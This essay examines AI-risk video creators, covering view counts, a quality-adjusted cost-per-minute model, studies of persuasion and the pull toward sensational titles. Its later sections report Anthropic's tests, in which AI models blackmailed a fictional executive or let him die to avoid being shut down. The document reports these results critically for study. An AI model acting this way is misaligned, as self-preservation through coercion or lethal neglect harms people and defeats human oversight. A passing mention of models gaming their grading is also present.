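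Views on the Future of Life Institute's channel are much more concentrated in a few videos. When Trazzi checked in September 2025, the channel had 17 million views, of which about 12 million came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war and only about 1 million from the institute's podcast. Abramovitch's comparison of channels had mistakenly credited all 17 million to the podcast. A channel's total can therefore overstate how many views its interview show gets.

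Interviews generally seem to draw fewer viewers than films do. The main 80,000 Hours channel, where the charity posts its podcast, averages 22,000 views across 451 videos, according to OutlierKit's *80,000 Hours YouTube channel analysis*. Commenters on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* reported that the first film on AI in Context, a channel the charity had just opened, had 178,000 views by the third day and 800,000 later.

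Subscriber numbers are a poor guide to how many views a video will get. Spartz's biggest video got more than 30 times as many views as Species had subscribers in April 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the video had flopped at first.

Views of Trazzi's TikTok clips from the summer of 2025 also varied widely. A clip of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussing whether ChatGPT conversations would stay private in a lawsuit had 600,000 views, and one of him discussing chatbots that flatter their users had 400,000. A clip of the technology critic Tristan Harris describing an Anthropic experiment on blackmail had 176,000, and one of Daniel Kokotajlo explaining how AI progress might suddenly speed up had 55,000. Altman's fame and the everyday subjects probably both helped his clips. Trazzi posted some clips that were only loosely about safety because he hoped they would make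 viewers more receptive to warnings later, but view counts can't show whether they did.

### Borrowed audiences

Using a version of Abramovitch's method, Miles estimated that viewers had spent 97 million minutes on his AI videos for Computerphile, a channel he doesn't control. That is about twice the total for his own channel, and the two add up to roughly 144 million minutes. Abramovitch believes that much of Miles's own audience found him through Computerphile.

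The biggest podcasts offer far larger audiences. Steven Bartlett's interview show, The Diary of a CEO, had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on November 1, 2026, according to *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (Podnews, 2026), a press release from the company behind the show. That is 45 times as many as Rational Animations has. Bartlett has interviewed AI researchers who warn about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but neither makes a living as an independent creator. A creator with a small channel may find it much harder to get an invitation.

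A guest can't assume that all 21.3 million of the channel's subscribers will watch. *The Diary Of A CEO passes Joe Rogan* (PodSubs, 2026) reports that the channel had 1.03 billion views from January 1 to October 30, 2026. The channel published 87 full episodes in almost exactly the same period, but the total also includes views of Shorts and older episodes, so the new episodes averaged less than about 12 million views each.

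Science channels can introduce the subject to people who weren't looking for it. One commenter on a list of AI safety video makers said the French video that CeSIA advised on had nearly 5 million views and had plausibly reached more than 10 percent of French adults. France has roughly 54 million adults, so 5 million views would equal about 9 percent of them even if every view came from a different adult in France.

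Creators who work only in English miss many of these people. About 261 million of The Diary of a CEO's views in 2026, a quarter of the total, were on non-English audio tracks. One commenter suggested that AI in Context start sister channels in other languages, noting that the German and Spanish versions of the science channel Kurzgesagt had about 2 million subscribers each. A small creator would have to spend money and time on translation, but it might reach more new viewers than another English video on the same subject.

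A single episode on a general channel probably reaches the largest share of newcomers. Examples are the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored and guest appearances on business or entertainment podcasts. Doom Debates, AI safety newsletters and technical interview shows mostly serve people who are already interested, since few others would choose a two-hour conversation about alignment. Miles's audience on Computerphile falls somewhere in between, since those viewers like computing but many had probably never thought about AI risk.

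There is a little evidence that general channels bring people into related communities. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, 17 people said they first heard of the movement from a YouTube channel, and nine of them named one of two French channels, Science4All and Monsieur Phi. The sample is tiny and the survey asked about effective altruism, so this is only weak evidence about how people discover AI risk.

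Short clips can also lead people to longer programmes. Trazzi recalled Dwarkesh Patel saying that about 30 percent of his podcast's growth came from clips. A creator who expects the same result needs long videos or podcasts for those viewers to watch or hear next.

### Who watches

Few creators publish their audience's age, sex or country. Trazzi did so to answer the assumption that TikTok would reach mainly young people with short attention spans. In September 2025, 88 percent of his TikTok audience was over 25, and 61 percent was over 35. A third lived in the United States, and more than half lived there or in other rich countries such as Britain and Australia. His best-performing clips were often two to three and a half minutes long, which may partly explain why he attracted older viewers.

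Janet Oganah told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70 percent of her audience were women. Her followers include people in Britain, the United States, East Africa and the African diaspora elsewhere. She was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. Her experience supports the Frame Fellowship's reason for recruiting a wider range of presenters, although one example can't show whether her background, her subject or TikTok's recommendations attracted this audience.

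Creators can also misjudge where to find the people they want to reach. Trazzi gave Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work at the Center for AI Safety, as an example of someone short videos might reach. Blair replied that she had never used TikTok and had been reading LessWrong well before she heard of TikTok. She suspected that many of the most motivated people deliberately avoid feeds like TikTok's. Trazzi accepted this but argued that wider public awareness was valuable too.

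Analytics companies offer age and sex breakdowns for channels whose owners haven't published their own. OutlierKit, for example, infers these from public information such as video titles and the other channels that viewers watch, so the figures may be less precise than they look. A creator who needs reliable figures for a sponsor or funder should use the platform's own statistics.

### Views that creators pay for

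Creators can pay YouTube to show a video as an advert, and these views may count towards the video's public total. Abramovitch estimated that a view of roughly 15 seconds costs about 3 cents, so $600 would buy 20,000 views. Anyone who estimated watch time by assuming that each viewer saw a third of a two-hour episode would count each of these views as 40 minutes instead of roughly 15 seconds.

Trazzi suggested comparing likes with views. He described a podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes, or 0.25 percent, and thought an unpromoted video would normally have 20 to 40 times as many likes. That would be 5 to 10 percent of views, which seems too high as a general rule. AI Explained's 116,000 likes on 3.11 million views come to 3.7 percent. At that rate, the podcast would have had about 15 times as many likes as it did.

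If the podcast's ordinary viewers liked it as often as AI Explained's viewers like its videos, and nobody who saw it as an advert liked it, its 50 likes would imply about 1,300 ordinary views. The other 18,700 would have come from promotion. A low ratio of likes to views is a reason to ask the creator about advertising, but it doesn't prove that they bought views. Casual viewers may like videos less often than devoted fans, and likes can be faked.

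Trazzi saw nothing wrong with paying to promote a good video, and said some creators were open about it. Abramovitch reported that The Cognitive Revolution did so, and argued that advertising can introduce people to a video they would otherwise miss. Another commenter doubted that viewers who came through advertising were as valuable, because they had not chosen to watch. Creators could settle much of this disagreement by publishing paid and unpaid views separately.

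### After the September resignation

Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had 159 million views on X by September 10, 2026, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so probably far fewer people read it. Even so, discussion of existential risk had reached people well beyond its usual audience.

Coxon was not the first to give this warning, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that earlier warnings had not caught on, but that by September a year of AI breakthroughs and incidents had made the public more receptive, so fear spread. If so, creators who had spent years explaining AI risk may have been lucky in their timing, provided new readers went on to find their work.

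It is unclear whether many did. None of the channels in the table has published comparable subscriber counts from just before and just after the resignation. Rational Animations was already growing faster by August, so a higher total in December would not by itself show that Coxon's post had helped. The Diary of a CEO added more than 7 million subscribers in 2026, but it covers many subjects and had been growing all year.

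Some of the new attention went to people who rejected the warning. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) described getting many messages after sharing a sceptical thread on Instagram. Some came from anxious people, and others from people who couldn't see why anyone would say their own industry was working toward human extinction. Tenbarge replied in a newsletter, most of which was behind a paywall.

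## What the attention costs and what viewers do with it

A donor who wants more people to hear about AI risk can fund a creator, buy adverts or spend the money on something other than video. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which YouTube channels were most cost-effective. They followed the example of GiveWell, which compares global health charities by how much good they do with a donation. They began with video because its audience was the easiest to measure.

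### Putting a price on a minute

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect the length and view count of every video on each channel. Where creators hadn't sent their own watch times, he estimated them as a third of length times views. He counted the creator's time as a cost, even if unpaid, and valued it at what they could earn elsewhere. He then subtracted any ad and sponsor income from the total cost.

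Chen and Abramovitch did not think all minutes were equally valuable, so they multiplied them by three weights. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and usually falls between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch suggested it could reach a billion for a video watched only by the US president. The fidelity weight reflects how important the message is and how well it comes across. An average Robert Miles video scores 1, and a video scores 0.5 if the evaluator would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles. The message weight runs from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to -1, for the opposite. Someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development. The result is a number of quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

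QAVM per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight) ÷ cost

For Miles, they estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing at a cost of $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave him weights of 1 each for fidelity and message and 12 for audience, which raised his score to about 380. With Rational Animations' audience weight of 4, he would have scored 126.

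Abramovitch estimated that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. YouTube adverts buy about 8 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar, and paying people the average global wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10. A 30-second Super Bowl advert that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million viewers also buys about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if its mostly American audience is given a weight of 3.

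Much of this gap comes from the weights. Before weighting, Miles's channel got about four times as many minutes per dollar as YouTube adverts. After weighting, it scored 47 times as high, but the adverts were not weighted. Adverts aimed at computer science students would deserve a high audience weight too. However, the advert figures leave out the cost of making a video to show.

Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their audiences, ranked near the top on value for money, as did well-produced videos of ordinary YouTube length. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent more than all the other channels combined. AI in Context did well despite spending over $100,000 on one film, although Chen said he might have expected cheap, simple videos to be the best value.

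The Cognitive Revolution's position depends on the value assigned to Nathan Labenz's time. If Abramovitch had used Labenz's actual pay, the show's costs would have equalled its revenue, and his formula would have required dividing by zero. He instead used his own higher estimate of what Labenz's time was worth, and admitted that the show didn't fit the formula.

### Disputes over the scores

Michaël Trazzi objected that the study's figure of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar badly undercounted his TikTok audience. He added up his statistics and found 4.15 million viewer-minutes between mid-June and September 10, or about 160 per dollar at a cost of $26,000.

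Abramovitch reached that cost by including pay for 13 weeks of Trazzi's work, even the weeks he had worked unpaid. He counted unpaid work for every creator, because otherwise people could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. This doubled the costs he counted for Drew Spartz. The rule makes sense for a donor who expects to support someone for years. But Liron Shapira takes no pay from Doom Debates, so for now a donor gets his time for free.

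Even with the right number of minutes, Abramovitch and Trazzi would have scored the TikTok account very differently. Abramovitch's three weights for it multiplied to 0.1, which would give 16 QAVM per dollar. Trazzi's multiplied to about 1, which would give 160 and put him among the good channels. Trazzi had first set his fidelity weight at 0.9, then halved it after another commenter found that implausible for TikTok and he saw what Abramovitch had given other channels.

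Miles also thought his score was too low, because the study counted far more than his $300,000 in grants as costs and left out his Computerphile videos. Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include income Miles had given up while paying for his own work. The table shows how his score changes with these choices.

| Minutes counted | Cost | Audience weight | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
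| 31.6 million (the study's estimate) | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| 31.6 million (the study's estimate) | $1 million | 12 | 380 |
| 46.4 million (his channel's real total) | $1 million | 12 | 560 |
| 144 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 12 | 1,700 |
| 144 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 12 | 5,700 |

The last two rows overstate his cost-effectiveness because they leave out whatever Computerphile spent on the videos. Reasonable people could also disagree about his score by a factor of ten or more.

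Miles's audience weight of 12 came partly from Abramovitch's informal survey, in which nearly all of about 50 people named Miles first. Abramovitch met about 46 of them at Mox in San Francisco or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Trazzi pointed out that even if everyone at such gatherings watches Miles, most people who watch Miles may be nothing like them. If 1,000 people in AI safety watched a channel with 100,000 viewers, they would make up 1 percent of its audience.

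Abramovitch accepted that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety, but he defended a high weight because many of Miles's viewers are young people who enjoy technical problems. He used income as a rough check, since the average American earns about seven times the world average. Chen wondered whether a random person in the world was the right baseline. If the average American counted as 1 instead of 7, Miles's 380 would fall to 54. The channels would stay in the same order, but their lead over unweighted adverts would shrink.

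Some readers objected to valuing every minute equally. Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, Species with 35, Miles with 7, Rational Animations with 5 and Doom Debates with 1. Abramovitch replied that people hardly ever act on a clip shorter than a minute, and that he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. His preference implies that an hour is worth at least 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, and the formula values it at 30 times. Settling the question would require knowing how many minutes each person had watched across a channel, which creators can't see.

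The study also measured average cost, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy. Shapira argued that the study undervalued new shows, which spend heavily at first in the hope of growing. Abramovitch refused to include forecasts because every creator would predict growth. That is sensible for judging past work, but it doesn't help a donor choose among beginners. A donor who funds beginners also has to count the channels that fail, but the study covered only established ones.

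One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Donors buy nets to prevent malaria, and they pay for videos in the hope that viewers will do something about AI risk.

### What two expensive films achieved

AI in Context has published the most detailed results for individual videos. Its first film dramatises the *AI 2027* scenario, and its second is about the time Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. The table comes from *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, in which Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme at 80,000 Hours, reported the results in December 2025.

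| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. Before any weighting, the first film got about 545 viewer-minutes per dollar and the second got about 154. Both got far more than adverts, which got 8. A forecast of the second film's viewing per dollar based on the first would have been more than three times too high.

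The subject explains some of the difference. Messinger noted that a BBC film about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful, and a video about the scenario by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did eight times as well as her average. The second film came out three months later, but both had already received most of their views.

An hour of video is cheap compared with the rest of the charity's work. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported spending $10.38 million in 2024, when people spent about 579,000 hours with its material. That is about $18 an hour. But Messinger thought an hour of video might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour reading the charity's website, because viewers are less attentive and less likely to be the people it wants to reach. At a three-hundredth, the equivalent of one reading hour would cost $33 from the first film and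 $117 from the second. Messinger still considered that good value compared with some of the charity's other programmes.

The retrospective gives no figures for how many viewers followed the links to courses, careers advice and other next steps. Messinger said the team didn't know who was watching or whether their behaviour changed. The team wanted viewers to do something but hadn't decided what. When 80,000 Hours released its third film, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer in the past, and built a new web page to help viewers choose one.

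80,000 Hours has better evidence for some of its other work. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports that a survey of 91 organisations identified about 181 new placements from its job board. The charity has published nothing similar for the films, though a job board's effects are much easier to track because it sends people directly to employers.

Over two and a half years, the charity spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and sponsorships with YouTubers. The results generally met or beat its expectations, but in 2025 an internal analysis found that the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into its own material, starting with video. A creator whose sponsor has looked only at views may therefore lose that sponsor once it looks at what the viewers did.

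### Emails and careers

The best evidence of viewers acting comes from the Siliconversations video about emailing representatives. Trazzi reported that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. Viewers sent the emails with a tool built by ControlAI.

The film ControlAI commissioned from Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video. At the same rate of emails per view, it would have produced 35,000 emails. After talking to people at both organisations, Trazzi believed it had produced far fewer than the Siliconversations video. He put this down to how relentlessly Siliconversations had asked people to write.

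If a funder wants people to message politicians, this is a strong argument for commissioning direct appeals, even from small channels. The two audiences may also have differed, since a small channel's regular viewers may be more willing to do what its presenter asks. One person may have sent several emails, and Trazzi had no figures on how politicians responded. The film could still have been the better way to introduce people to the subject.

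The evidence on careers is mostly anecdotal. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi has met quite a few people at AI safety organisations and researcher training programmes who discovered the subject through his podcast. These people are probably telling the truth, but some of them might have found the field anyway.

If Miles's videos brought in only those three people for $1 million, each recruit cost about $333,000. If they brought in 30, each cost about $33,000, well below the $80,000 to $100,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid some researchers for a single year. Abramovitch was not trying to count Miles's recruits, so the true number is almost certainly above three, but nobody knows by how much.

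Career changes are also slow. Abramovitch thought people often needed one to three years of contact with effective altruism's ideas before making a major change, so many who first heard about AI risk from a film in 2025 would not have changed careers yet. Clicks and sign-ups would give earlier evidence. Trazzi suggested that 80,000 Hours and ControlAI publish how much traffic their websites received after each film or collaboration.

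### Do the warnings change beliefs?

Experiments can test whether a warning changes what people think, which view counts can't show. The largest recent ones appear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

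The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this rise was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many comparisons made. The effects are small, but participants had read only a few sentences.

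In the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent evidence that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, a common complaint about people who give such warnings. Participants thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. A creator can therefore probably discuss extinction without making the audience care less about immediate harms.

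A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), looked at a longer presentation. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if its development went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change theirs.

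The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points, and none of them lowered theirs. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This is more encouraging for creators who reach newcomers than for shows whose viewers already know the arguments. But there was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to sound more worried. The comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and Soares, who gave the talk, was one of the researchers. The audience was unusual too, since its average estimate before the talk was already about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

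*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts to read either material about AI risk or a baseline article. Readers generally liked the risk material, especially an excerpt by Stuart Russell. Their concern rose only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the increase.

A pilot study by Wilson reported much higher figures. After about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks, 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation of AI. Most of the increase in concern was modest, since only 21 percent said they were much more concerned. Asking people whether they have changed their minds is also less reliable than comparing their answers with a control group's, because participants can guess what the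 researcher hopes to hear.

None of these studies shows how long the effect lasts. Kestin and Soares questioned people on the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi did not follow up with their participants. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of these dangers, has reported that 22 percent of people who saw its media work changed their minds and stayed persuaded. The founder multiplied that rate by estimated readership to estimate that 1.8 million people had been persuaded, but conceded that the readership figures might be too high.

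A creator could run a better test fairly cheaply. They would show half of a group of volunteers a film about AI risk and the other half a film about something else, then ask everyone the same questions a week later and again after six months. The six-month answers would show whether the film had a lasting effect.

Public awareness seems to have grown. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people, without mentioning AI, to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It later reported that 24 percent of the American public named AI or something similar. With about 300 respondents, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points. Creators may have contributed to this, but ChatGPT and years of news coverage did too, and the survey can't separate their effects.

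### Worried, but about other things

A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still do nothing about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, and only about 2 percent both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. Another video arguing that catastrophe is likely would add little for most of the people who already expect one.

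The Seismic Foundation thinks communicators should talk about more familiar harms. Its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, published in July 2025 as *On the Razor's Edge*, found that people worried AI would damage their own lives, including their relationships. That November, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, from Seismic and two other organisations, argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings about extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure. Their explanation was that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and can't easily connect human extinction to their own lives.

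Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* summarises a paper in which researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. It reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. It also favours creators such as Janet Oganah who focus on jobs.

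But a message can mobilise people without getting them to support what the creator wants. Someone who watches a video about layoffs may demand retraining or limits on automated hiring, neither of which would stop a company from building a system that it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for rules that reduce the larger risks too. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to ask people after watching which laws they support, as well as how worried they are. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policies in their second experiment, but their participants had read only headlines.

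## The pressure to sensationalize

A creator whose income depends on views has a financial reason to make AI sound as dangerous as possible. The pressure starts with the title, which viewers see before they hear any of the argument.

### From a click to an income

When YouTube recommends a video, people see its title and thumbnail, and most scroll past. The share who click is the click-through rate. YouTube uses clicks, watch time and signs of satisfaction, such as survey answers, to predict who else would want the video. If the early results are good, it recommends the video more widely. More views bring in more ad revenue and higher sponsorship fees, so the creator has good reason to make the next video like the last one that did well.

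Suppose YouTube shows a video 100,000 times under a plain title. If 4 percent of people click and they watch for five minutes on average, the video gets 4,000 views and 20,000 minutes of watch time. A more alarming title might raise the click-through rate to 6 percent, which would bring 6,000 views and, if people still watch for five minutes, 30,000 minutes. But if viewers feel cheated and leave after three minutes, the total is 18,000 minutes, less than with the plain title. An alarming title works best when the video is alarming too, so creators are under pressure to sensationalize both.

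Early differences can grow quickly. If YouTube recommended the successful version another million times and dropped the plain one, the successful version would end up with 66,000 views and the plain one with 4,000. At $4 per thousand views, the creator would earn $264 instead of $16. YouTube doesn't publish its formula, and real recommendations change more gradually than in this example.

Veronica Hylak told Shapira that she had tried to stay neutral and show both sides, but that this engaged viewers less. This was her impression, and she gave no figures.

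### What headline experiments found

The best evidence on wording comes from Upworthy, a website that became hugely popular in the early 2010s through its enticing headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines that visitors saw more than 205 million times in total. They counted positive and negative words using a standard word list, and adjusted for each headline's length and complexity.

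In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39 percent, so one negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline.

Robertson and colleagues had expected words associated with fear to attract clicks too, but those words slightly reduced clicks. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The study therefore supports the idea that negative headlines get more clicks, but not that frightening ones do. The researchers suggested that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that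 people share negative news more, though negative news is not always frightening.

Changing a whole headline can matter far more than adding one negative word. Robertson and colleagues describe a test in which the best headline had a click-through rate of 0.92 percent and the worst 0.21 percent. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same archive in which one headline got 12.3 percent and another 5.5 percent. The headlines differed in many ways, so negativity may explain only a little of the gap in each case.

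Readers may also tire of such headlines. Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues thought this might be because the style was no longer new. Gligorić and colleagues recount that in November 2016 Facebook announced changes to its recommendations to limit the spread of clickbait. So a creator who relies on shocking titles risks losing views if people get bored of them or the platform changes its rules. But the Upworthy tests are more than a decade old and measured clicks on articles, so they are only a rough guide to videos about AI.

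### Audience capture

Creators can also come to exaggerate without ever deciding to, through audience capture, a gradual drift toward whatever their existing audience rewards. Suppose a channel has 10,000 regular viewers, half of whom prefer calm explanations and half alarming ones. The creator makes a few alarming videos, and each month a fifth of the remaining viewers who prefer calm leave. After six months, only about 1,300 of them are left, and nearly four-fifths of the audience prefers alarm. The creator then correctly concludes from the comments and watch time that viewers want more alarming videos.

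Creators face different pressures depending on their audience. A book reviewer in the Frame Fellowship's first group told Shapira that her viewers were hostile to almost anything involving AI. They might welcome any attack on the technology, even an inaccurate one. A podcast for founders and investors may get a better response when it is optimistic.

Nobody appears to have measured audience capture among people who explain AI risk, and it is hard to distinguish from an honest change of mind. A Berlin creator in the same Frame group said she had started covering AI about two years earlier and had become alarmed only seven months before the talk. If her videos got darker around then, a viewer couldn't tell from the videos alone whether she was responding to the evidence or to her audience. A better test would be whether a creator's claims tend to change after new research or after a hit.

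### How "blackmail" became "murder"

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the video's title with "murder". By his account, the video then reached 10 million views.

The new title probably helped, but this was not a controlled test, and the video may also have benefited from luck or growing public interest in AI. In the Upworthy tests, one negative word made a difference of only a few percent. A single word could have had such a large effect here only if it was unusually powerful or if the extra clicks led YouTube to recommend the video much more widely.

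Viewers need to know what Anthropic did to judge whether the title was fair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes tests of 16 models from several companies, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put each model in a fictional company and let it read company emails showing that someone who planned to shut it down or replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair for blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

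The murder in Spartz's title came from a more extreme version of the blackmail scenario. A fictional executive was trapped in a server room with rising heat and little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most models would let him die when they were due to be replaced and their goal also conflicted with his plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely in reality than the blackmail scenario.

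The researchers had also deliberately "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and they wrote that real workplaces would usually offer other options. The 96 percent figure therefore shows what a model did when those were its only choices, not how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. The result is still worrying, because the researchers never asked the models to blackmail anyone.

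*AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), a blog post by Playing in the World Game, includes a transcript of a video that appears to be Spartz's. The narrator gives the blackmail rates accurately and explains early on that this was an experiment. He also reports that telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate only from 96 to 37 percent. But he opens by saying that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee". He calls the prompts "totally neutral" and never mentions that Anthropic had limited the models' choices or considered the lethal scenario contrived. The prompts may have been neutral in that they didn't suggest blackmail, but the situation still pushed the models hard toward it.

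Anthropic later offered an explanation for its models' behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that most of Claude's safety training at the time had consisted of ordinary chats, in which it couldn't take actions such as sending emails. In the unfamiliar test, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way it expected an AI in that story would, probably partly because it had learned from science fiction. The video's narrator instead points to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown.

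In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. These scores don't prove the models are safe in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warned that training on close copies of a test can remove bad behaviour there without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it behaved worse than some later models in situations unlike those it had trained on. The narrator told viewers in 2025 that they were already using the models in the video, so someone who watches it now needs to know what has changed.

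Researchers, like creators, wanted a memorable result. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral". The researchers had designed it to make an impression before Spartz looked for a stronger title.

Spartz has since turned to stories of AI takeover, which he told The Philadelphia Inquirer evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". A story can make an abstract argument easier to follow, and viewers who know it's invented won't mistake it for news. But its details can make it feel more likely than it is. If a takeover story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening as told. Creators can deal with this by telling viewers which steps have evidence behind them and which they made up.

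### Frightening claims and misleading ones

A frightening claim is not necessarily exaggerated, and for creators who believe the danger is high, a reassuring title would be misleading. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at about 50 percent, thinks most people who cover AI sound far too calm.

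The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such a distraction, but they did not test whether the warnings help the companies. A creator can explain Christiano's forecast and the reasons for it, then tell viewers that other experts reject it. That would still be frightening, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about how uncertain the forecast is.

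A commenter on LessWrong criticised a video that presented a 70 percent chance of extinction as an estimate from two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The narrator suggested that the work of leading researchers had probably gone into the chatbots' "risk calculations". The commenter called this a very misleading account of how chatbots work. The video's makers had also asked for a blunter, more entertaining version of the answer. When a newer model gave a lower estimate of 40 to 50 percent, the video added that the model became more pessimistic when told to be completely honest, blunt and realistic. A chatbot can repeat or invent a number without calculating anything, so its answer is not evidence that extinction is likely.

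Creators can also mislead people with a true statement if they leave out its conditions. "Most leading AI models would let a man die to avoid being shut down" is close to what Anthropic found, but it lets viewers imagine a real man in an ordinary workplace. Adding "in a contrived simulation" would correct most of that impression. "AI tried to murder an employee" is worse because no real employee was involved.

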